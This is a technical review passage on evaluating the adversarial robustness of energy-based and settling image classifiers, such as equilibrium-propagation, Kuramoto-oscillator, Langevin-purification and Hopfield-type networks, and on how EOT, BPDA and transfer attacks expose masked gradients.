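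Zach's experiments also suggest that the effect fades. He trained small networks on 5,000 pictures of clothing and tracked an estimate of how strongly the output can react to the input. Larger β made the task harder and the network more robust, as his theory predicts, but it also made learning much slower. With 50,000 pictures, the pattern was far less consistent. He points out that once a network fits its training images almost perfectly, the gradient of the loss at the output is close to zero, so the adversarial state hardly differs from the ordinary one.

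Comparing EP-CNNs trained with −β only, +β only and both would test the adversarial explanation directly. Symmetric nudging did best under attack, which is weak evidence against this explanation, but one-sided nudging also gives a poorer estimate of the weight gradient, and this could hide any benefit to robustness.

### Distilling the equilibria into a feedforward network

*Distilled Feedforward Networks Are As Robust as Energy-Based Models*, a 2025 follow-up, trains a feedforward student to reproduce the equilibria of a teacher trained with equilibrium propagation. The student then classifies in a single pass, without settling. The study reports that the student is about as robust as its teacher to white-box attacks, black-box attacks and natural corruptions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with much faster inference. *Initialized Equilibrium Propagation for Backprop-Free Training* (2019) had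 already trained a feedforward network to predict the fixed points of a slower settling network, also for speed.

The student is relevant to the question of masking because its input gradient comes from ordinary backpropagation through a few layers, with no solver, residual or long free phase to distort it. If the student matches the teacher under a strong white-box attack, the robustness doesn't depend on settling at test time, which would count against the idea that the network absorbs a perturbation while it settles. The protection would lie in the mapping from images to internal states that equilibrium propagation learned, and a feedforward network can evidently copy that mapping.

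This result would also make it less likely that the teacher only appears robust because its gradients are masked. A student that copied such a teacher should be easy to fool, because the masking comes from settling, which the student doesn't do. Real robustness could plausibly carry over, since *Adversarially Robust Distillation* found that a student can inherit much of its teacher's robustness even when it learns from the teacher on clean images alone.

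But the student's robustness can't prove the teacher's, because the two networks agree on the training images but may respond quite differently to perturbed ones. Copying internal states instead of labels might also make a network more robust regardless of the teacher. Training a student in the same way on the states of a plain CNN would test this. The student's own gradients could also be masked if it learns to imitate clipped units by saturating its activations or its loss.

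A transfer attack from the student to the settling teacher would connect the two networks more directly and test whether the teacher's gradients are masked. The student is an unusually good stand-in for the teacher because it learned to match the teacher's internal states as well as its labels.

### Larger networks and weaker feedback

Since the EP-CNN experiments, others have trained bigger and more accurate networks with equilibrium propagation, but they mostly haven't attacked them. E P and Srinivasan report only clean accuracy, the resources used in training, and weight statistics. Their network with four convolutional layers reaches 92.84% on CIFAR-10, almost five points above the EP-CNN, because of a different activation function and more varied training images. Both changes could affect robustness, so the attack results for the EP-CNN may not apply to this network. Their 13-layer network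 adds skip connections, which let an error signal travel from the output to the image in five backward steps instead of nine. That should help gradient-based attacks as much as it helps training.

In *Harnessing uncertainty when learning through Equilibrium Propagation in neural networks*, Peters and Talatchian (2025) studied tolerance to physical uncertainty in the hardware. They found that deep networks could learn up to a critical level of uncertainty and did best just below it. This uncertainty is random, whereas an adversary picks the worst direction, so the result is weak evidence about robustness to attacks.

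The largest network so far is the one in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*. On full-size ImageNet photos, the correct label was missing from its top five guesses 13.23% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the same network trained by backpropagation. The work was about accuracy and the choice of nudging method, but the network would be a very convenient target. Its energy is the sum, over all layers, of half the squared difference between a layer's state and what the layer below predicts:

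E = ½ Σ ‖hₖ − fₖ(hₖ₋₁)‖²

With no nudge, one forward pass brings every energy term to zero, so the free equilibrium is the output of a feedforward network. These networks are trained with equilibrium propagation but have no feedback or settling at test time. If they resist PGD better than otherwise identical networks trained with backpropagation, the training rule explains the difference. If they don't, feedback and settling are the next possible sources of robustness to examine.

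*Toward Practical Equilibrium Propagation* (Liu and Chen, 2025) describes a way to weaken feedback by multiplying all feedback weights by a factor, often 0.01 or 0.1, while leaving the forward weights unchanged. The network then settles much faster, and Liu and Chen remark that its dynamics resemble those of a feedforward network. A small convolutional network needed 20 free-phase steps instead of the 200 in earlier work, and reached 99.14% accuracy on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, their convolutional network scored 75.04%, close to the 75.45% of its counterpart trained with backpropagation. Training was robust to noise in the weights and states.

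If feedback protects the EP-CNN, its robustness should shrink as the feedback scaling factor falls from 1 towards 0.01. Training several networks at different settings and attacking each with the same long PGD run would test this. Clean accuracy would have to be roughly equal across the settings. Strong feedback sometimes prevents these networks from settling, so the evaluator would also need to check the residual at settings near 1. Scaling only the feedback makes the connections asymmetric, which rules out the nudging method for computing the input gradient, so the attacker should unroll the dynamics or use implicit differentiation.

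## Models with random starting states or noisy settling

The networks in the previous sections always give the same output for the same image. Others start from a random state or add noise while they settle, so their outputs and input gradients vary from run to run. An attacker who differentiates one run gets the gradient for the random numbers in that run, but the classifier draws new ones when it labels the adversarial image.

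### Averaging over random runs

A single rotating unit shows how large this variation can be. Its state is an angle ψ, the image pulls it towards an angle φ, and each update is

ψ ← ψ + arctan(10 · sin(φ − ψ))

The score is sin ψ after three updates, and the attacker wants its derivative with respect to φ at φ = 0. The derivative is 3.2 if the unit starts at 5°, 0.5 if it starts at 60°, and −0.6 if it starts at 170°. The average over all starting angles is positive, about 0.76, so an attacker who draws 170° pushes the image the wrong way.

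Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues use against randomised defences, averages the gradient over many runs. If r stands for the random numbers in a run, the attacker wants to raise the expected loss. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

∇ₓ E[ℓ(x, r)] = E[∇ₓ ℓ(x, r)] ≈ (1/K) · Σ ∇ₓ ℓ(x, rₖ)

where the sum runs over K independent draws. If single-run gradients have a standard deviation of σ, the variance of their sum is Kσ². Dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K², which leaves a standard deviation of σ/√K. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs.

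PGD under an l-infinity limit needs only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Suppose a pixel's average gradient is one fifth of σ, the standard deviation across runs, and the errors follow a normal distribution. The estimated sign is then wrong 42% of the time with one run, 33% when averaging five, 19% with 20 and 2% with 100. Errors also partly cancel over an attack, because PGD draws new random numbers at every step. An attack of 100 steps with five runs each uses 500 runs in total.

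Randomness can also make an attack look more successful than it is. Suppose a classifier labels an unaltered image correctly in 90% of runs. An attacker who tests that image up to 20 times and stops at the first mistake will claim success 88% of the time. The evaluator should therefore classify the attack's final image again with new random numbers.

Basins of attraction can make EOT fail even though its formula is exact. The unit s = tanh(2s + x) from the earlier examples has attractors at −0.9575 and +0.9575 when x = 0. If it starts at a random point between −1 and 1, raising x by a small amount δ moves the ridge between the basins down by about δ. An extra δ/2 of the starts then settle at the upper attractor, which is 1.915 higher than the lower one, so the average settled state rises by about 0.96δ. The attractors also move, but that adds only 0.10δ.

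After 20 updates, the unrolled gradient reflects the moving ridge only in runs that start within a few millionths of it. A sample of 20 runs will almost certainly include no such start, so the average slope will be 0.10 instead of 1.06. If a second unit subtracts 0.2 from the slope, as in the two-unit network described earlier, the EOT average points the attack in the wrong direction. To avoid this, the attacker can differentiate an earlier state or measure how the average score changes when x moves by a larger amount.

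### Steps that are hard to differentiate

Some defences include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding the pixel values. For these, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real step on the forward pass but uses the derivative of a smooth substitute on the backward pass. If the step g cleans an image and leaves it nearly unchanged, the simplest substitute is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

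∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and applies that gradient to the original. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. The forward pass still has to use the real cleaning step. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both passes, the attack became useless against one defence and many times weaker against another.

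The identity can be a poor substitute even for a simple cleaning step. Suppose g replaces two pixels with their average, and the classifier's score is three times the first pixel minus twice the second. The score after cleaning is the average of the two original pixels, so the attacker should raise both to increase it. BPDA gives a gradient of (3, −2), so PGD raises the first pixel and lowers the second by the same amount, which leaves the average, and therefore the score after cleaning, unchanged.

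### Artificial Kuramoto oscillatory neurons

The Kuramoto model describes how coupled oscillators fall into step. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, used a version of it to build networks that they call AKOrN. Each unit is a vector xᵢ of length one with N components, and it updates by

Δxᵢ = Ωᵢxᵢ + Proj(cᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼxⱼ)

xᵢ ← (xᵢ + γΔxᵢ) / ‖xᵢ + γΔxᵢ‖

Ωᵢ makes the unit rotate on its own, Jᵢⱼ couples it to unit j, and γ is the step size. Proj removes the part of the push that lies along xᵢ. The image enters through cᵢ, which is clamped, meaning it stays fixed during the updates. Because the starting directions can be random, an attacker needs EOT.

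The convolutional classifier has three blocks of three updates each. A readout after each block computes the lengths of weighted sums of the oscillators and passes them on as the next block's c. The final readout gives the class. An attacker can store and unroll all nine updates exactly, so the solver errors that weakened attacks on DEQs don't arise.

"Settling" is a loose description of such a short run. Miyato and colleagues prove that the continuous-time model lowers an energy function if its couplings are symmetric and its rotations meet certain conditions. They dropped these constraints in their trained networks because the networks performed better without them.

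They trained the classifiers without adversarial images and attacked them with AutoAttack at an l-infinity limit of 8/255, adding EOT for the oscillator networks. The CIFAR-10 results are as follows:

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.41% | 0% |
| Repeated convolution, no oscillators | 93.46% | 0% |
| AKOrN, convolution, N = 2 | 88.91% | 58.91% |
| AKOrN, convolution and attention, N = 2 | 91.23% | 51.56% |
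| AKOrN, convolution and attention, N = 4 | 93.51% | 0% |

Repeating a convolutional layer gave no protection, and neither did oscillators with four components. Lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because a ResNet trained on noisy images had 83.9% clean accuracy and 25.5% under attack, while an AKOrN with 84.6% clean accuracy had 64.9% under attack.

When Miyato and colleagues removed the projection from that AKOrN, its clean accuracy rose to 89.9% and its accuracy under attack fell to 0.1%. This is surprising, because they describe the projection as affecting only the length of each unit's update before normalisation. The one-oscillator example suggests a possible reason. Close to the target direction, an update with the projection multiplies the remaining angle by 1 − κ, and one without it by 1/(1 + κ), where κ is γ times the strength of the push. At κ = 10, these factors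 are −9 and 0.09, so the oscillator settles quickly without the projection, but with it overshoots and ends up jumping between about +41° and −41°.

Miyato and colleagues show the N = 2 oscillators fluctuating from step to step. If those fluctuations come from overshooting, they could make single-run gradients noisy and EOT unreliable. But they could also regularise the network and make it genuinely harder to fool. The N = 4 network also uses the projection but has no robustness, so overshooting would have to depend on the learned weights as well as the projection. Plotting robust accuracy against the number of EOT samples would help separate these explanations. If accuracy keeps falling as the number of samples increases, the gradients from fewer samples were too noisy.

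The other evidence is mixed. Adversarial images made for AKOrN at the much larger limit of 64/255 show interpretable changes, which counts against masking, as it did for the EP-CNN. The networks also perform well under random noise and natural corruptions, but neither involves an attacker. Miyato and colleagues call AKOrN "robust by design", but say that explaining the difference between N = 2 and N = 4 will take further experiments and mathematics.

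### Oscillatory predictive learning

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) added a pretraining stage to AKOrN and tested the result more thoroughly. During pretraining, the network learns, without labels, to predict its representation of one altered view of an image from another view. It then learns to classify labelled images. Neither stage uses adversarial examples. Habibi and colleagues call the combination oscillatory predictive learning, or OPL.

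Their main test is the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. It contains only the two PGD variants and leaves out FAB and Square Attack. With 20 EOT samples at 8/255, OPL kept 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five trained networks, and 50.44% on CIFAR-100. They also ran several other attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Attack at 8/255 | OPL accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
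| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack for randomised models | 76.63% |
| PGD images made for a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

The PGD attacks used five restarts and five EOT samples. PGD got stronger with more steps, and Square Attack was weaker than the gradient-based attacks. Habibi and colleagues take both results as signs that the gradients are informative. They describe Square Attack outperforming gradient-based attacks as a standard sign of gradient masking.

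In the last row, images made for an ordinary ResNet-50, without any access to OPL, fooled OPL more often than AutoAttack did with full access. AutoAttack therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 6% of the test images. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that their AutoAttack figure isn't a worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it.

An attacker can try both AutoAttack and the transfer attack on each image and keep whichever result works. AutoAttack fooled OPL on about 10% of all images, and the transfer attack fooled it on about 16%. The combined attack would leave 70.6% accuracy if the transfer attack succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, and about 60% if the two never succeeded on the same image. Comparing the results image by image would give the actual figure.

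The transfer attack also weakens the case for the pretraining:

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack, 20 samples | Transfer from ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKOrN | 84.99% | 64.98% | 67.05% |
| OPL | 86.81% | 76.63% | 70.59% |

Pretraining appears to add 11.65 points of robustness under AutoAttack. Under the transfer attack it adds 3.54 points, about half of which matches the increase in clean accuracy. For AKOrN alone, the white-box attack is slightly stronger than the transfer attack, as is normal. So pretraining may have both made the network somewhat more robust and made OPL's gradients less useful to an attacker.

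Random starting states don't seem to be the cause, since a version of OPL without them kept 76.81% accuracy, about the same as the randomised one. Averaging more runs can't improve an attack on this version, because every run is identical. This version would be the best target for further tests, since an evaluator could run the standard AutoAttack on it, compare its gradient with finite differences, and transfer adversarial images from AKOrN, whose architecture is much closer to OPL's than a ResNet's is.

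The other ablations do suggest that the oscillators matter. The same pretraining left a ResNet-50 with 0.17% accuracy under attack, compared with 0.31% without pretraining. Raising N from 2 to 4 in OPL increased its clean accuracy to 92.06% but reduced its accuracy under attack to 0.03%. Running five updates per block instead of three lowered clean accuracy to 65.36% and accuracy under attack to 54.05%. If settling closer to an equilibrium protected the network, the extra updates should have helped.

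Two networks listed with the same settings in the table of extra experiments also differed in robustness. One kept 75.85% accuracy under attack and the other kept 30.13%. The table may omit a setting that differed between them, or the gap may be ordinary variation between runs. Variation this large would be surprising, though, because the main result varied by less than a percentage point across five runs.

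Habibi and colleagues also report that training OPL took 358 times less computation than training a leading adversarially trained network, which has 73.71% accuracy under standard AutoAttack. They warn that the attack protocols differ. OPL's transfer result, 70.59%, is below 73.71%, so its AutoAttack lead over adversarial training doesn't show that it is more robust. But if that 70.59% holds under a stronger attack, it is remarkable for a network trained without adversarial images.

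### Purification with Langevin dynamics

Another family of defences uses noisy settling to clean the image before an ordinary classifier sees it. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu proposed one in *Stochastic Security*, with long noisy runs that start from the image. The energy function assigns low energy to typical images, and each Langevin update moves the image downhill and adds random noise:

x ← x − (η²/2) · ∇E(x) + η · noise

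In purification, the attacker's image sets only the starting state, and its influence shrinks during the run, as in an associative memory. If the energy has curvature k along a direction, each update multiplies a displacement in that direction by 1 − η²k/2. Over 100 updates, a factor of 0.95 leaves 0.6% of the displacement and a factor of 0.999 leaves 90%. Purification therefore removes perturbations along high-curvature directions but barely reduces those along low-curvature ones.

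The original image's features shrink in the same way. A long enough run retains no information about its starting point, so it would remove every perturbation along with everything the classifier uses to identify the object. The defence can work only if the features that identify the object lie along shallower directions, or in deeper valleys, than the perturbations an attacker can make.

Noise can also change a label, because the run may cross a ridge by chance. The attacker can make such a crossing more likely by moving the image towards the ridge. Gradients from individual runs may reflect little of this increase in probability, as in the example with the random starting state. Averaging the classifier's output over several purified copies makes the defence more stable, but the attacker can compute the same average. As with the DEQ ensemble, the attacker must then use the gradient of the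 loss at the average output.

A full white-box attack differentiates through every Langevin update and averages the gradients over several runs. With 20 PGD steps, 20 EOT samples and 100 Langevin updates, attacking one image takes 40,000 evaluations of the energy gradient, plus the backward passes. BPDA avoids these backward passes by treating purification as the identity function, so its gradient doesn't reflect which changes purification will remove. A BPDA attack may use much of its perturbation on those changes, so its failure is weak evidence of robustness.

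Denoising defences have failed this way before. Athalye and colleagues used a small l2 perturbation to reduce the accuracy of one, proposed by Guo and colleagues for ImageNet, to 0%. Newer purifiers use diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it step by step with a trained network. Habibi and colleagues list CIFAR-10 accuracies of 71.29% and 70.47% for two of them under AutoAttack with EOT. Those figures come from gradient-based attacks, which can overstate a randomised model's robustness, as OPL's transfer result shows. The figures also don't apply to Langevin purification, because its cleaning process and gradient are different.

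### Dense associative memories

In *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, Krotov and Hopfield (2017) attacked a memory network that classifies without settling. Its 784 visible neurons hold the pixels of a handwritten digit, and its ten classification neurons start in the "off" state. The network updates each classification neuron once by comparing the energy with that neuron on and with it off. An attacker can differentiate this single update like a feedforward layer, so repeated settling can't have masked the gradient.

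The network measures how well each of its 2,000 learned memories matches the image and raises positive matches to the power n. If one memory has a match of 11 and another a match of 10, the first counts 1.21 times as much at n = 2 and 17 times as much at n = 30. When n is large, the network nearly copies the label of its best-matching memory. This makes it similar to the nearest-neighbour classifier often used to illustrate masked gradients, so its gradient needs testing even without settling.

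Krotov and Hopfield tested whether the gradients were useful for an attack by moving each image towards the network's second-choice label. They followed the gradient of that label's objective in steps of fixed length until the first and second choices were equally good, then took one more step. This fooled each network on nearly all of its own images for n = 2, 3, 20 and 30, so the gradients were useful at all four values.

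Krotov and Hopfield based their claim of robustness on how well attack images transferred between networks. The n = 30 network correctly classified 97% of the images made for the n = 2 and n = 3 networks, but images made for n = 30 fooled the networks with small n. They attribute this to how the images look. At small n the attack adds faint speckles, while at n = 30 it produces what looks like a blend of two digits, which a person might also misread.

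The transfer test favours the defender because each image lies only one step past the boundary of the network it was made for. Suppose a digit is 1.0 from the boundary of the n = 2 network and 1.5 from that of the n = 30 network, in the same direction. The attack stops just past 1.0 and fails to transfer, although moving the image just past 1.5 would fool both networks. A fairer test would move every image by the same distance ε and attack the n = 30 network directly. The blended digits suggest that the n = 30 network would do better than the others, but the results don't give a robust accuracy because ε wasn't fixed.

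### What the 2026 theorem covers

*Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory* studies memories that do settle. The experiment described earlier let an adversary flip neurons before each sweep of updates. The paper's theorem concerns a network of N neurons and p stored patterns, with interactions of order n. It guarantees recovery if the adversary flips no more than a share ρ of the neurons per sweep, where

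ρ < α/2, with α = 1/n − 2(n − 1)p/Nⁿ⁻¹

For n = 3, N = 500 and p = 7,500, α is 0.213, so the limit is about 53 neurons per sweep.

The proof assumes that each sweep corrects at least a share α of the wrong neurons, and that the state's overlap with the stored pattern stays above a threshold γ. These conditions give a stricter limit than the theorem's, ρ ≤ α(1 − γ)/2. If γ = 0.6, the limit in the example falls from 53 neurons to 21. The theorem's weaker limit isn't enough for recovery, because with 50 flips per sweep, the recurrence in the proof allows 184 of the 500 neurons to remain wrong indefinitely, which is an overlap of only 0.26. *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory* also proves that one sweep corrects every wrong neuron if interference between the stored patterns is small enough.

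This kind of argument could give a limited certificate for images. Suppose each neuron starts at the value of one black-or-white pixel and every state with an overlap above 0.6 recovers the right pattern. An image with an overlap of 0.7 can then have 5% of its pixels flipped, or 25 out of 500, before it reaches the threshold. But the condition on interference must hold for the stored patterns, and the paper notes that memories of CIFAR-10 images degrade much faster than memories of random patterns because the images resemble one another. The theorem also doesn't cover clamped inputs or small changes to many grey-level pixels.

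### Restricted Hopfield networks

In *Robust Auto-associative Memory via Convolutional Restricted Hopfield Networks*, Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2026) put a convolutional encoder in front of a Hopfield-type network to reconstruct damaged photos. They report much lower reconstruction error under adversarial attack than for two other kinds of memory, often by a factor of ten. Reconstruction error doesn't measure robust accuracy, because a classifier may mislabel a nearly perfect reconstruction or recognise the object in a poor one.

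Their network also has an obvious source of masked gradients, a step between the encoder and the Hopfield part that replaces every value with its sign. This step turns 0.01 into 1 and −0.01 into −1, but its derivative is zero on both sides of zero. Ordinary backpropagation therefore gives a gradient of zero at every pixel, although a tiny change to the image can flip many signs. BPDA easily gets around this by using the derivative of a smooth function such as tanh on the backward pass. The reported advantage is evidence of robustness only to the extent that the attacks used such a substitute or didn't need gradients.
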